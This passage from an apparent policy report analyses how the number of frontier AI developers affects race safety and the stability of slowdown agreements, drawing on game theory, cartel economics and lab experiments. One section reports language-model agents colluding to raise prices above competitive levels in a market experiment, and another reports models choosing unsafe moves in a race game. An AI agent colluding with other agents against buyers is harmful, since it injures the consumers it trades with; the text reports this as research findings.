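*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) most directly challenges the 2013 model. In its model, the race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join. Each player chooses how powerful to make its technology. Technology above some unknown level of power destroys everyone, so the chance of catastrophe depends on the most powerful technology built. If everyone survives, the players compete for a prize in a Tullock contest.

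A player below the highest level chosen can always become more powerful without adding to the risk, because another player is already taking that risk. So all players choose the same level in any equilibrium where nobody randomises. The benefit of going slightly above that level is proportional to (N − 1)/N², the term from the Tullock table, so it falls as players join. The loss a player risks by doing so falls much less because, as Polborn points out, a player that triggers a catastrophe dies however many others die, and whether or not it would have won the prize.

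Polborn gives a formula for the case where risk rises linearly with power. If winning is worth a tenth as much to the players as avoiding catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the most powerful technology (an exponent of 30), the risk of catastrophe is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 12% with twenty. With an exponent of 3, the risks are 7%, 4% and 1%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, at any number of players, but Polborn follows earlier work in treating the safest one as the one players would naturally choose.

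The result holds the players' values fixed while their number grows. But Polborn also shows that the player who most wants to win determines the level for everybody. With the exponent at 30, the risk is 35% for four players who value winning at a tenth of avoiding catastrophe. If a fifth joins who values winning twice as much, the risk rises to 48%. So even where a larger number of players would by itself make each one more careful, a newcomer who cares more about winning can more than cancel that effect. This is close to Bostrom's worry about large pools of competitors.

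Gan's result is the opposite of Polborn's. In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable during the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. With N labs, each is responsible for only 1/N of the total danger, so it ignores most of the harm its own speed might do to the others. Each lab also has N − 1 rivals to take the commercial prize from.

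Gan combines these pressures into a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Across the same three cases, the share of computing power that goes to capability research rises from 11% to 50% to its maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because capability research is already at its maximum.

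These levels aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and tuned the contest so that three labs would devote 50% to research. The labs choose their pace, but the share of computing power they devote to safety is fixed at 5%. The model shows only the direction of change as more labs join, and even that depends on how danger adds up. If each new lab brings its own fixed amount of danger instead of a share of a constant total, the commercial pressure to race peaks at three labs, and each one may slow down as more join. Total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

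*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Polborn had found the reverse a year earlier, using a model in which removing restrictions uses no resources. Frontier developers do have to divide staff and chips between speed and safety, so the 2026 model is the better guide to how they allocate resources. The earlier one may be a better guide to how they decide whether to release a finished AI model.

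### Races where teams imitate success

The models so far assume that everyone works out the best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that teams copy whoever is doing well. Teams race through a number of rounds towards a large prize. A safe team gives up some of its payoff to take precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team takes no precautions and moves at a higher speed v, but then loses everything with probability p.

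If the prize is large and close, a population of safe teams does better than a population of unsafe ones whenever p is above 1 − 1/v. At v = 1.5 that is 0.33. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of teams in a race. The conduct that spreads by imitation does. Safe behaviour wins out only if

p > 1 − 1/(N · H · v), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all N teams are safe, because a single unsafe team would outrun the rest. An unsafe team can win whatever the others do. At v = 1.5, unsafe development takes over when the risk is below a threshold of 0.78 with two teams, 0.94 with five and 0.99 with twenty. So with five teams, unsafe development takes over at risks from 0.33 to 0.94 even though everybody would be better off safe. These thresholds stay the same if the setback hits all the teams instead of only the unsafe one.

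Han and colleagues find a different pattern when the prize is far off and teams depend mainly on the income from each round. Safe conduct is then common, and where individual and collective interests conflict, the group would often do better if teams took more risks. The range of conditions that produce this conflict again grows with the number of teams. More racers therefore widen the gap between what is good for one team and what is good for all, but that gap doesn't always mean teams are too reckless.

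Each team in the model always develops safely, never does, or starts safely and then responds to what the others did. These options are crude, but unlike the 2013 model, they capture how one careless developer can be enough to make the rest worse off for taking care.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they were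 tied.

Playing Unsafe created a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and their taste for risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices. An unplanned analysis found stronger patterns. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of advantage cut the odds by about a quarter.

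The evidence for that second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and weaker than the evidence for the reaction to the opponent. The pattern is barely statistically significant in the fullest version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers leave out the player's first move. It also seems to vanish or reverse after a player's own Unsafe move.

Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment tests how a player's position and a rival's conduct affect choices, but not how the number of rivals does. Its results allow only a rough guess about number. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that people chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. If rivals acted independently at that rate, a player with one rival would see an unsafe move in 56% of rounds, and a player with four rivals would see at least one in 96%.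 If people imitate even a single unsafe rival, larger races would be much less safe. But people might respond to what most of their rivals do, in which case the number would matter less.

Pham and colleagues varied the number of players, using language models to play the game. Across 180 races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rises steadily with group size, and the comparison is confounded because the payoffs also changed. When everyone played Safe, each player earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. The researchers decline to treat the differences as an effect of group size. Language models also may not follow the game well. In a separate check, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the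 rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### How far the assumptions matter

The race in the 2013 paper happens only once, whereas real developers release model after model and can respond to what their rivals did last time. This may support restraint that a single race would not. The next section, on agreements, covers how this effect depends on the number of developers.

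A more serious problem is that the 2013 model gives every team the same enmity, and the result that only the runner-up matters depends on this. By the same calculation, a rival that is Δᵢ behind and has its own enmity eᵢ stays out only if the leader's safety is at most Δᵢ/eᵢ. To keep every rival out, the leader has to stay within the smallest of these limits, which may not be the runner-up's. For example, a runner-up that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.6. If a third team is 0.4 behind but considers losing as bad as a disaster, its limit is 0.4. Adding that team raises the risk from 40% to 60%, although the leader's lead is unchanged. When enmity varies between rivals, each additional near-peer makes it more likely that a team close behind is desperate to win.

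Assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster also probably understates how much the number of developers matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for two states and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows. If, for example, each developer near the frontier independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.8% with the leader and one near-peer, and 18.5% with the leader and three. Each of the four would have to halve its own risk, to about 2.5%, to bring the total back to 9.8%. Of the models above, only Polborn's gives much reason to expect that.

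A team that learns it is far behind may stop competing, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as one way in which information lowers risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a compatible result for two states. A laggard that is weak, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but one that is close behind and strongly hostile will take the risk. This fits reasonably well with the experiment, where players were rarely too far behind to catch up with a few unsafe moves. The result is also a good reason to count only near-peers rather than every company that trains a large model.

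But developers may be slow to give up. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect achieving advanced AI to do them more harm than good. A firm that quits loses its chance of winning but is still exposed to any catastrophe its rivals cause.

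## Why agreements get harder to keep as parties are added

Developers that would all prefer a slower race can try to agree on one. To succeed, they have to bargain over terms, join, comply, check whether the others are complying, and punish those who aren't. Most of the theory about these steps comes from economists who study price-fixing cartels and political scientists who study treaties. Although a cartel harms the public and a safety agreement is meant to protect it, both require rivals to give up a private advantage for a common gain.

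The number of parties is one more than the near-peer count, because the leader has to join too. An agreement among all developers within six months of the frontier would have two parties in the sparse world, four in the crowded one, and seven or eight on the December 2026 profile.

### Bargaining

Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that extra players make it harder to notice a common interest and to settle on terms that serve it. Oye compared the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of 1914, when statesmen had to work out which countries mattered, what each wanted and what all of them would accept. The two crises differed in many other ways, so the comparison only illustrates the argument.

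The number of parties matters partly because, if all of them must make the same cut in their pace of progress, the least willing party determines its size. Suppose the maximum cut each developer would accept is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 60%. With n parties, the expected cut is then 60/(n + 1) percent, which is 15% with three parties, 10% with five and about 3% with twenty.

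The parties could instead make unequal cuts or pay one another, but then they have more to bargain over. A leader will probably want equal cuts, which preserve its lead, while the followers will want terms that let them catch up. The parties could also leave out the least willing developers. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) describes a similar choice in environmental treaties, between deep, long-lived agreements among a few countries and shallow ones among many.

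An agreement that was difficult to negotiate can still be durable. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that international regimes, the rules and institutions states use to manage a shared problem, are easier to maintain than to create.

### Joining

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to obtain things all their members want. Each member gets only a small part of the benefit of its own contribution, and it benefits from the others' contributions whether or not it makes one. The economist Thomas Schelling later asked how small a group could be and still gain by cooperating when no one else did.

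Suppose each developer that holds back gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 4 to every developer, including itself. One developer holding back alone would have a net loss of 6, and two would lose 2 each. Three would gain 2 each (3 × 4 − 10), so Schelling's smallest group is three, no matter how many other developers exist. The political scientist Duncan Snidal used this idea in 1985 to argue that a few states can keep cooperation going without one dominant power.

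*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses payoffs of this kind to show why such a group has trouble growing. If five developers all held back, each would gain 10. But if one left, it would get 16, because the other four would still gain 6 each and would keep holding back. In a group of three, the two left behind would lose by holding back, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. The agreement therefore settles at three members, and everyone else benefits without joining.

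| Developers | Total gain if all hold back | Total gain if three hold back | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20 | 1,400 | 210 | 15% |

For an agreement of twenty to hold in the same way, each developer's restraint would have to be worth only about 0.52 to each of the others. If one left, the other nineteen would lose by continuing, so nobody could leave and still benefit. But with all twenty taking part, each would gain only 0.4. Barrett's main result is that a self-enforcing agreement can include many parties only if there is little to gain from it. Depending on the problem, an agreement can fail with three countries or hold with 200. Barrett (1994) had already reached a similar conclusion about environmental treaties, using two different models.

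Selten's theoretical paper *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) puts the line between few and many at five firms. In its model, each firm decides whether to join cartel talks without knowing what the others will decide, and those that join can make binding agreements on output. A standard linear market shows how such a line can arise. If a monopolist would earn 100, each member of a cartel of n firms earns 100/n. A firm that stays out and sets its output after the cartel has chosen its output earns 25. With four firms, a firm earns 25 whether it joins or stays out, but with five it earns 20 by joining and 25 by staying out.

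The number of firms that can sustain a cartel changes if the cartel can't commit to its output first. When the cartel and the outsider choose output at the same time, the outsider earns 44, more than the 33 it would get in a cartel of three. Lecture slides by Milliou give a matching result, in which two firms form a cartel but three or more stay independent. The "four are few" result therefore depends on the rules of one model, and there is no reason to expect the same number for AI developers.

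Karp and Simon (2012) showed that Barrett's result depends on the particular examples economists had used, and that under other conditions a stable group can be large even when the gains are large. In the example above, each additional member adds the same benefit. If restraint were worth little until nearly everyone joined, each developer would know that refusing would wreck the agreement, so many could join. AI may be like this if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But then the agreement also fails if a single developer cheats or refuses to join.

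### Complying

When rivals interact repeatedly, a party that cheats can expect the others to retaliate in later rounds. Whether the prospect of retaliation deters a party depends on its discount factor δ, the weight it gives to a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 100 next round is worth 90 now.

Mariuzzo (2021), in *Collusion and Cartels*, derives how patient firms must be under a "grim trigger", where everyone cooperates until somebody cheats and then competes forever. Suppose n firms sell the same product, buyers go to the cheapest, and the cartel's total profit per round is π. A loyal firm earns π/n in every round, which is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) in total. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of π once and earns nothing afterwards. Loyalty pays if

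δ ≥ (n − 1)/n

In the second case, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets a single price. A cheat that expands its output lowers the price for itself too, and the others still sell what they had planned. With linear demand and equal constant costs, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1)

| Parties (n) | Minimum δ, price-cutting | Minimum δ, quantity-setting | All comply, at 95% each | Pairs of parties |
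|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 86% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 77% | 10 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 66% | 28 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 36% | 190 |

The two cases differ mainly in how much a firm gains by cheating. With five firms, cheating multiplies a firm's profit for one round by five in the price-cutting case but by only 1.8 in the quantity-setting case. The punishment also differs, because quantity-setting firms still earn a profit after the cartel collapses. Two quantity-setting firms therefore need slightly more patience than two price-cutting firms to keep an agreement, even though they gain less by cheating.

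Ordinary competition to sell AI models looks more like quantity-setting, since a company that gets a few weeks ahead doesn't take all the customers. Price-cutting is the closer comparison if a small advantage at the right moment gives a company a lasting advantage over everyone, as people who expect a winner-take-all race believe. An agreement meant for that moment should be judged by the more demanding threshold.

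Even that threshold may be too optimistic. Oye points out that repetition supports cooperation only if each round leaves the payoffs in later rounds largely unchanged, and that a surprise attack is closer to a game played once. A breach that wins the race would also be closer to a single game, because the winner need not fear retaliation. The discount factor δ therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the race continues. Suppose a round lasts three months, a developer gives next quarter's gains 97% of the weight of this quarter's, and there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody's breakthrough ends the race. Then δ is 0.97 × 0.9, or 0.87, which is high enough for seven price-cutting rivals to keep an agreement. If the chance of a breakthrough is 25%, δ falls to 0.73, and only three rivals can keep one.

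Bruttel found in an experiment with pairs of firms that cooperation was less likely when the threshold was higher, even though in theory any δ above the threshold is enough to sustain cooperation and a wider margin adds nothing. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the thresholds as a rough scale of how hard cooperation is to sustain.

The table's fourth column uses a cruder calculation, which assumes that each party complies with probability 95%, independently of the others. All n parties then comply with probability 0.95ⁿ. For full compliance to be as likely with twenty parties as with three, each of the twenty would have to comply with probability 99.2%. Real breaches are unlikely to be independent, because an economic slump or a technical surprise could push many developers to cheat at once, and a breach by one may provoke others. For the same average reliability, this clustering makes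 full compliance more likely than the table shows, but it also means that more parties tend to cheat when any do.

A company can also weaken an agreement before it enters the market. Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, found that a potential entrant can undermine a cartel in this way even if the enlarged group could cooperate perfectly after entry. AI is a growing market with several developers six to twelve months behind, so the current number of near-peers may understate how hard an agreement is to keep.

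### Detecting breaches

The thresholds assume that everybody notices a breach at once. Stigler (1964) argued that policing a cartel is a problem of information, since a firm that loses customers may not know whether a rival secretly cut prices or it was just unlucky. A commentary, *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), compares this with a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. If the true chance of losing a round is 30%, the chance of losing at least 20 is about 8%. The chance of losing at least 40 out of 100 is about 2%, and losing 400 out of 1,000 is practically impossible. Evidence of cheating eventually becomes convincing as it accumulates, but an AI agreement may not last long enough for that to happen.

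If the parties observe only a total, each breach becomes harder to detect as parties are added. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), firms see a market price that depends on their average output and on random demand. With n firms, one firm's cheating moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/n, while the noise stays the same size. The number of observations needed to detect it therefore grows roughly as n², so twenty firms need about 100 times as many as two. AI developers face this problem mainly with unreleased work, which they might have to judge from something like total demand for chips.

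Slow detection makes the patience condition harder to meet. If a party that cheats can take the whole profit for L months before the others react, the price-cutting condition becomes δᴸ ≥ (n − 1)/n, where δ is now the monthly discount factor. At δ = 0.98, up to 50 parties could keep an agreement if they caught breaches within a month. With a delay of six months the limit is eight, and with a year it is four. Faster detection can make up for a larger number of parties, at least in this model.

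False alarms have a similar effect. Mariuzzo works through a two-firm case, based on a 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which demand sometimes vanishes and a firm can't tell this from cheating. The firms have to punish anyway, even though both know that nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be safe. If a false alarm occurs in each round with probability α, the same calculation for n firms gives

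δ > (n − 1)/(n(1 − α))

Since δ is below 1, cooperation is impossible unless α, the chance of a false alarm in each round, is below 1/n, however patient the parties are. This limit is 50% for two parties, 20% for five and 5% for twenty. If each party open to inspection brings its own risk of a false alarm, the tolerable risk per party is lower still, at about 4.4% a round with five parties and 0.26% with twenty.

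### Punishing them

In most of these models, the punishment for cheating is that everyone goes back to competing. This would harm the other developers as well as the cheat, and might increase the risk of the catastrophe they had agreed to avoid. They might therefore prefer to overlook a breach, especially a small one.

Barrett argues that this problem grows with the number of parties. In the earlier example, the four remaining developers would each have to give up a gain of 6 to punish one defector. In a group of twenty, the remaining nineteen would each have to give up 66. In ordinary repeated-game theory, they would do so if each expected the others to. But Barrett also considers that the punishers could agree among themselves not to punish, and in a large group they would.

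In Barrett's basic case, a norm that parties keep their promises doesn't increase the number that can sustain full cooperation, even if every signatory follows it, because a party can still refuse to sign. The worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left, so a punishment strong enough to stop parties from leaving would also stop them from cheating.

Short, severe punishments can help sustain agreements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels, describes a "carrot and stick" scheme in which quantity-setting firms respond to cheating by flooding the market for one round, then return to cooperation. Any firm that fails to take part in the punishment starts another one. If production costs are small but above zero, the minimum δ is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))², or 0.11 for two parties, 0.25 for three, 0.44 for five and 0.82 for twenty. These values are all below the grim-trigger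 thresholds, but they still rise steeply. It's also hard to think of a safe way for AI developers to do the equivalent of flooding the market.

With more than two parties, retaliation also harms those that kept the agreement. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) studies strategies that let one firm fix a relation between its own profit and the average profit of its opponents. In numerical tests, one such strategy promoted cooperation between two firms but not among three. A likely reason is that a strategy that acts on the opponents' average profit doesn't single out the firm that cheated. A penalty aimed at one developer, such as cutting off its supply of chips, would avoid this difficulty and harm the others less than a return to racing would.

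### What happens in laboratory markets

Experiments mostly support the idea that larger groups find it harder to cooperate when people can't talk. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier quantity-setting experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms. Pairs cooperated to some extent, groups of three tended to produce the competitive amount, and groups of four or five never cooperated. More time doesn't seem to help larger groups cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds and found that pairs slowly became more cooperative, but no group of four did so permanently.

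Communication changes this a great deal. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had 168 students set prices between 0 and 100 in fixed groups, with all sales going to the firm with the lowest price. In the main version, groups could not communicate in the first part, but in the second they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. Each part lasted at least 20 rounds.

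| Firms | Average selling price, no talk | Average selling price, talk | Average run at the full price of 100, with talk | Chance of going from below 99 to 100 in the next round, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 rounds | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 rounds | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 rounds | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 rounds | 1% |

Groups of eight firms that could talk did slightly better than pairs that couldn't. By the price-cutting formula, the groups of eight would not be expected to cooperate at all, because the chance of another round after the twentieth was 5/6, below the 7/8 that eight firms need. Still, the larger groups charged less and rarely recovered once an agreement had broken down, and prices in the groups of eight drifted downwards. There were only six groups of each size, so the exact averages aren't very reliable.

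The groups of four gained most from talking. They were too large to cooperate without it but small enough to keep a spoken agreement. The gain from cooperation follows a similar pattern in the linear quantity-setting market. If a monopolist would earn 100, cooperation adds 5.6 to each firm's profit with two firms, 9 with four and 4.1 with twenty. Adding rivals can therefore make developers want an agreement more while making it harder to keep.

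Fonseca and Normann also had some groups of four talk first and then took away their ability to talk. These groups' average price afterward was 67, compared with 6 in the groups that had not yet talked. This fits Keohane's view that cooperation is easier to maintain than to create. In another experiment, however, Andres and co-authors found that messages raised prices only if they were very explicit about what the cartel would do. If the same is true of AI developers, a general promise to behave responsibly is unlikely to slow any of them down.

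Researchers have begun to run similar markets with AI systems in place of students. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level with two agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise from two to three doesn't fit the simple theory, although the groups of three took longer to settle.

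Differences between the parties also mattered. When one agent in a pair was patient and the other cared only about the present, the figure fell from 22% to 10%. It fell to 7% when one agent had less data about past prices than the other. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed it (21%), and the smaller model tended to follow the larger one. If that carries over to developers, unequal patience and unequal information would threaten an agreement more than a gap in capability would. It may not carry over, because these agents were selling goods and none of them stood to win a race.

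Public-goods experiments provide the main evidence against a general rule that large groups do worse. Each participant divides tokens between a private account and a common one, and each token in the common account pays a fixed amount to everyone in the group. In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. The groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the smaller ones when a token paid each member 0.30, but group size made little difference when it paid 0.75.

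One explanation is that the payment to each person stayed the same as the group grew. A token that paid each member 0.30 was worth 1.20 in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of 100. Safety can work like this, since avoiding a catastrophe benefits everyone and one party's benefit doesn't reduce another's. But the public-goods experiments measured average contributions, and a group can do well on average even if several members give nothing. In the price-setting experiments, one person could ruin the agreement by undercutting the others. An AI agreement is closer to the public-goods case if each developer's restraint lowers the danger a little, and closer to the pricing case if one holdout can undo the effect of everyone else's restraint.

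### Making a large agreement work like a small one

A common monitor, such as an international inspectorate, can reduce the number of inspection arrangements. Twenty parties need 20 with a monitor, instead of 190 if they all inspect one another, though three parties need three either way. A monitor can also give everyone the same information, which should help if unequal data undermines cooperation among developers as it did among Keppo's agents. Developers may be more willing to open their records to an inspector than to a competitor. But the parties still have to decide how to respond to a breach, and a monitor doesn't reduce the burden of punishing it.

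A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only if enough parties join, addresses the temptation to stay out. In the five-developer example, if the clause requires all five, each developer gets 10 by joining and 0, instead of 16, by refusing. But if one refuses, the other four would still gain 6 each by going ahead, so they will be tempted to drop the clause. It works only if they can commit to keeping it. The clause also gives every party a veto, which the least willing one can use to get better terms.

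Parties can also divide a commitment into steps. Oye gives the example of exchanging thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil, which is safer as a series of smaller payments and deliveries. Developers could similarly agree to a year of slower progress in monthly stages, each continuing to the next stage only with proof that the others had completed the last. If one cheated, the others would have slowed down for only about a month without its cooperation. This works only if progress can be checked monthly and no single month is decisive.

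Another option is to negotiate only with the parties that matter most. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests that climate talks would work better with only the twenty or so largest emitters. For AI, this would mean leaving out developers far behind the frontier until they get closer, and having terms ready for them when they do.

Governments could make the largest reduction in the number of parties. Of the ten developers in the December 2026 profile, six are American, three are Chinese and one is French. If each government bound its own companies by law, an agreement among ten developers would become one among three states. The price-cutting threshold would fall from 0.90 to 0.67, and the number of pairs from 45 to three. Barrett notes that where cooperation is legal, firms can write it into a contract that courts can enforce, so the agreement no longer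 has to be self-enforcing. Legislation also binds companies that would have refused to sign.

The companies still have to comply. If each of the six American developers did so with probability 95%, independently, the United States would keep its promise only 74% of the time. To reach 95% as a country, it would need each company to comply with probability 99.1%. A government has enforcement tools that no cartel has, including inspections, licences and criminal penalties, but it has to be willing to use them. Oye warned that domestic factions and bureaucracies can stop a state from carrying out its strategy, as when industries resist the removal of import barriers even though other countries are removing theirs.

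Having only two or three parties can also make agreement difficult. Snidal argued in 1991 that states' concern with relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with others, obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. If each cares solely about being ahead of the other, no deal can benefit both. With more states, two can cooperate and both gain ground on the rest. That helps with trade or technology sharing but not with a slowdown, since two states that slow down lose ground to a third that doesn't. The United States and China could escape this problem if they cared enough about avoiding a catastrophe that would harm them both. Each would then have to worry about only one other government's companies instead of seven or eight separate rivals.

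## How many developers must stop to buy a given delay

A halt doesn't have to include every developer, only those that could reach the frontier before the delay is over. When a group stops, the most capable AI stays at the leader's present level until a developer outside the group matches it. If outsiders keep their current pace, this takes as long as the smallest lag among them:

delay = the smallest lag among the developers that don't stop

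A delay of t months therefore requires a commitment from every developer whose lag is below t, including the leader. The table applies this rule to the sparse world (lags of 0, 3 and 12 months) and the crowded one (0, 3, 4, 5 and 12), with developers joining in order of lag.

| Developers that stop | Delay, sparse world | Delay, crowded world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 months |
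| 3 | No outsider left | 5 months |
| 4 | | 12 months |

A leader that stops alone gets a delay equal to its lead, which is three months in both worlds. A longer delay depends on the rest of the lag profile. To get a year, the leader needs one other developer to stop in the sparse world and three in the crowded one. In the crowded world, the second and third developers to stop add a month each, and the fourth adds seven. One refusal loses most of the benefit. If the developer four months behind the leader continues while the other three stop, the delay is four months instead of twelve.

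On the December 2026 profile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could together cause a delay of about three months by stopping. A six-month delay would require seven or eight developers to stop, and a year would require all ten. If all six American developers stopped, Moonshot would still reach the frontier in 3.1 months, so adding Meta, SpaceXAI and Amazon to the first three would gain almost nothing unless Moonshot stopped too.

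Developers behind the leader don't have to stop for the whole delay. One that stops for h months will reach the frozen frontier after h months plus its lag. For a one-year delay in the crowded world, the four developers closest to the frontier would have to stop for 12, 9, 8 and 7 months, or 36 developer-months in total. In the sparse world, only two would have to stop, for 12 and 9 months, or 21 developer-months in total. But these shorter halts would leave all the developers level at the end of the year.

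### If outsiders speed up or slow down

A halt may change the pace of developers that don't join it. If an outsider moves at r times its old pace, it arrives after lag/r months, so a 12-month lag becomes a delay of 8 months at r = 1.5 and 24 months at r = 0.5. The closest outsider may not arrive first. If it is four months behind and slows to half its pace, it takes eight months, and an outsider five months behind with an unchanged pace would overtake it.

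Outsiders would speed up if they could hire researchers from the halted developers, win customers who want newer models, or buy chips that the halted developers no longer need. The more developers stop, the more of these resources become available and the fewer outsiders there are to share them. The halted developers could limit this by keeping their researchers on safety work and using their chips to run existing models.

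Developers that don't join a halt would still slow down if their progress depends on copying the leader. The Substack post *America First*, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3, suggests that slowing American models alone might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. Its writer calls this speculation and asks for a measure of how much each non-American release relied on public American models. Even if they relied on them heavily, a halt would leave the existing models on sale, and followers could keep copying those until they reached the same level. Only then would they have nothing more advanced to copy. A halt would slow them sooner if the leader had not yet released its best model.

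The pace of outsiders matters more if danger begins above the frozen level. Suppose everyone was advancing at the same pace before the halt, and danger begins D months of progress above the leader's level. The leader would reach that point in D months without a halt, while the first outsider would reach it in (lag + D)/r months with one.

If the lag is 3 and D is 12, halting only the leader postpones danger from month 12 to month 15 at r = 1, and to month 30 at r = 0.5. At r = 1.5, the outsider arrives in month 10, two months earlier than the leader would have. The halt is counterproductive whenever r exceeds 1 + lag/D, which is 1.25 here. If the four developers closest to the frontier all stopped in the crowded world, the closest outsider would have a lag of 12, and the halt would be counterproductive only if r exceeded 2.

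The halted developers could also resume when an outsider caught up. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends a version of this. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead.

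### Weakest links

Economists call a joint effort "weakest link" when its result depends on the smallest contribution. A halt works this way, except that a developer's lag counts toward its contribution, so a developer far enough behind doesn't need to stop.

People have less reason to free-ride on a weakest-link effort, where the smallest contribution sets the result, than on an ordinary public good, because anyone who gives nothing gets nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with players who contributed one after another (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989). As predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest when only the largest contribution counted.

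People can still fail to coordinate if they doubt one another. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7, over ten rounds, without talking. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times their own number. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30 and nobody could gain by choosing less. If all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. But a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

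In all seven large groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from several studies of this kind, including those from these seven groups. The table gives the outcomes in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
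| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

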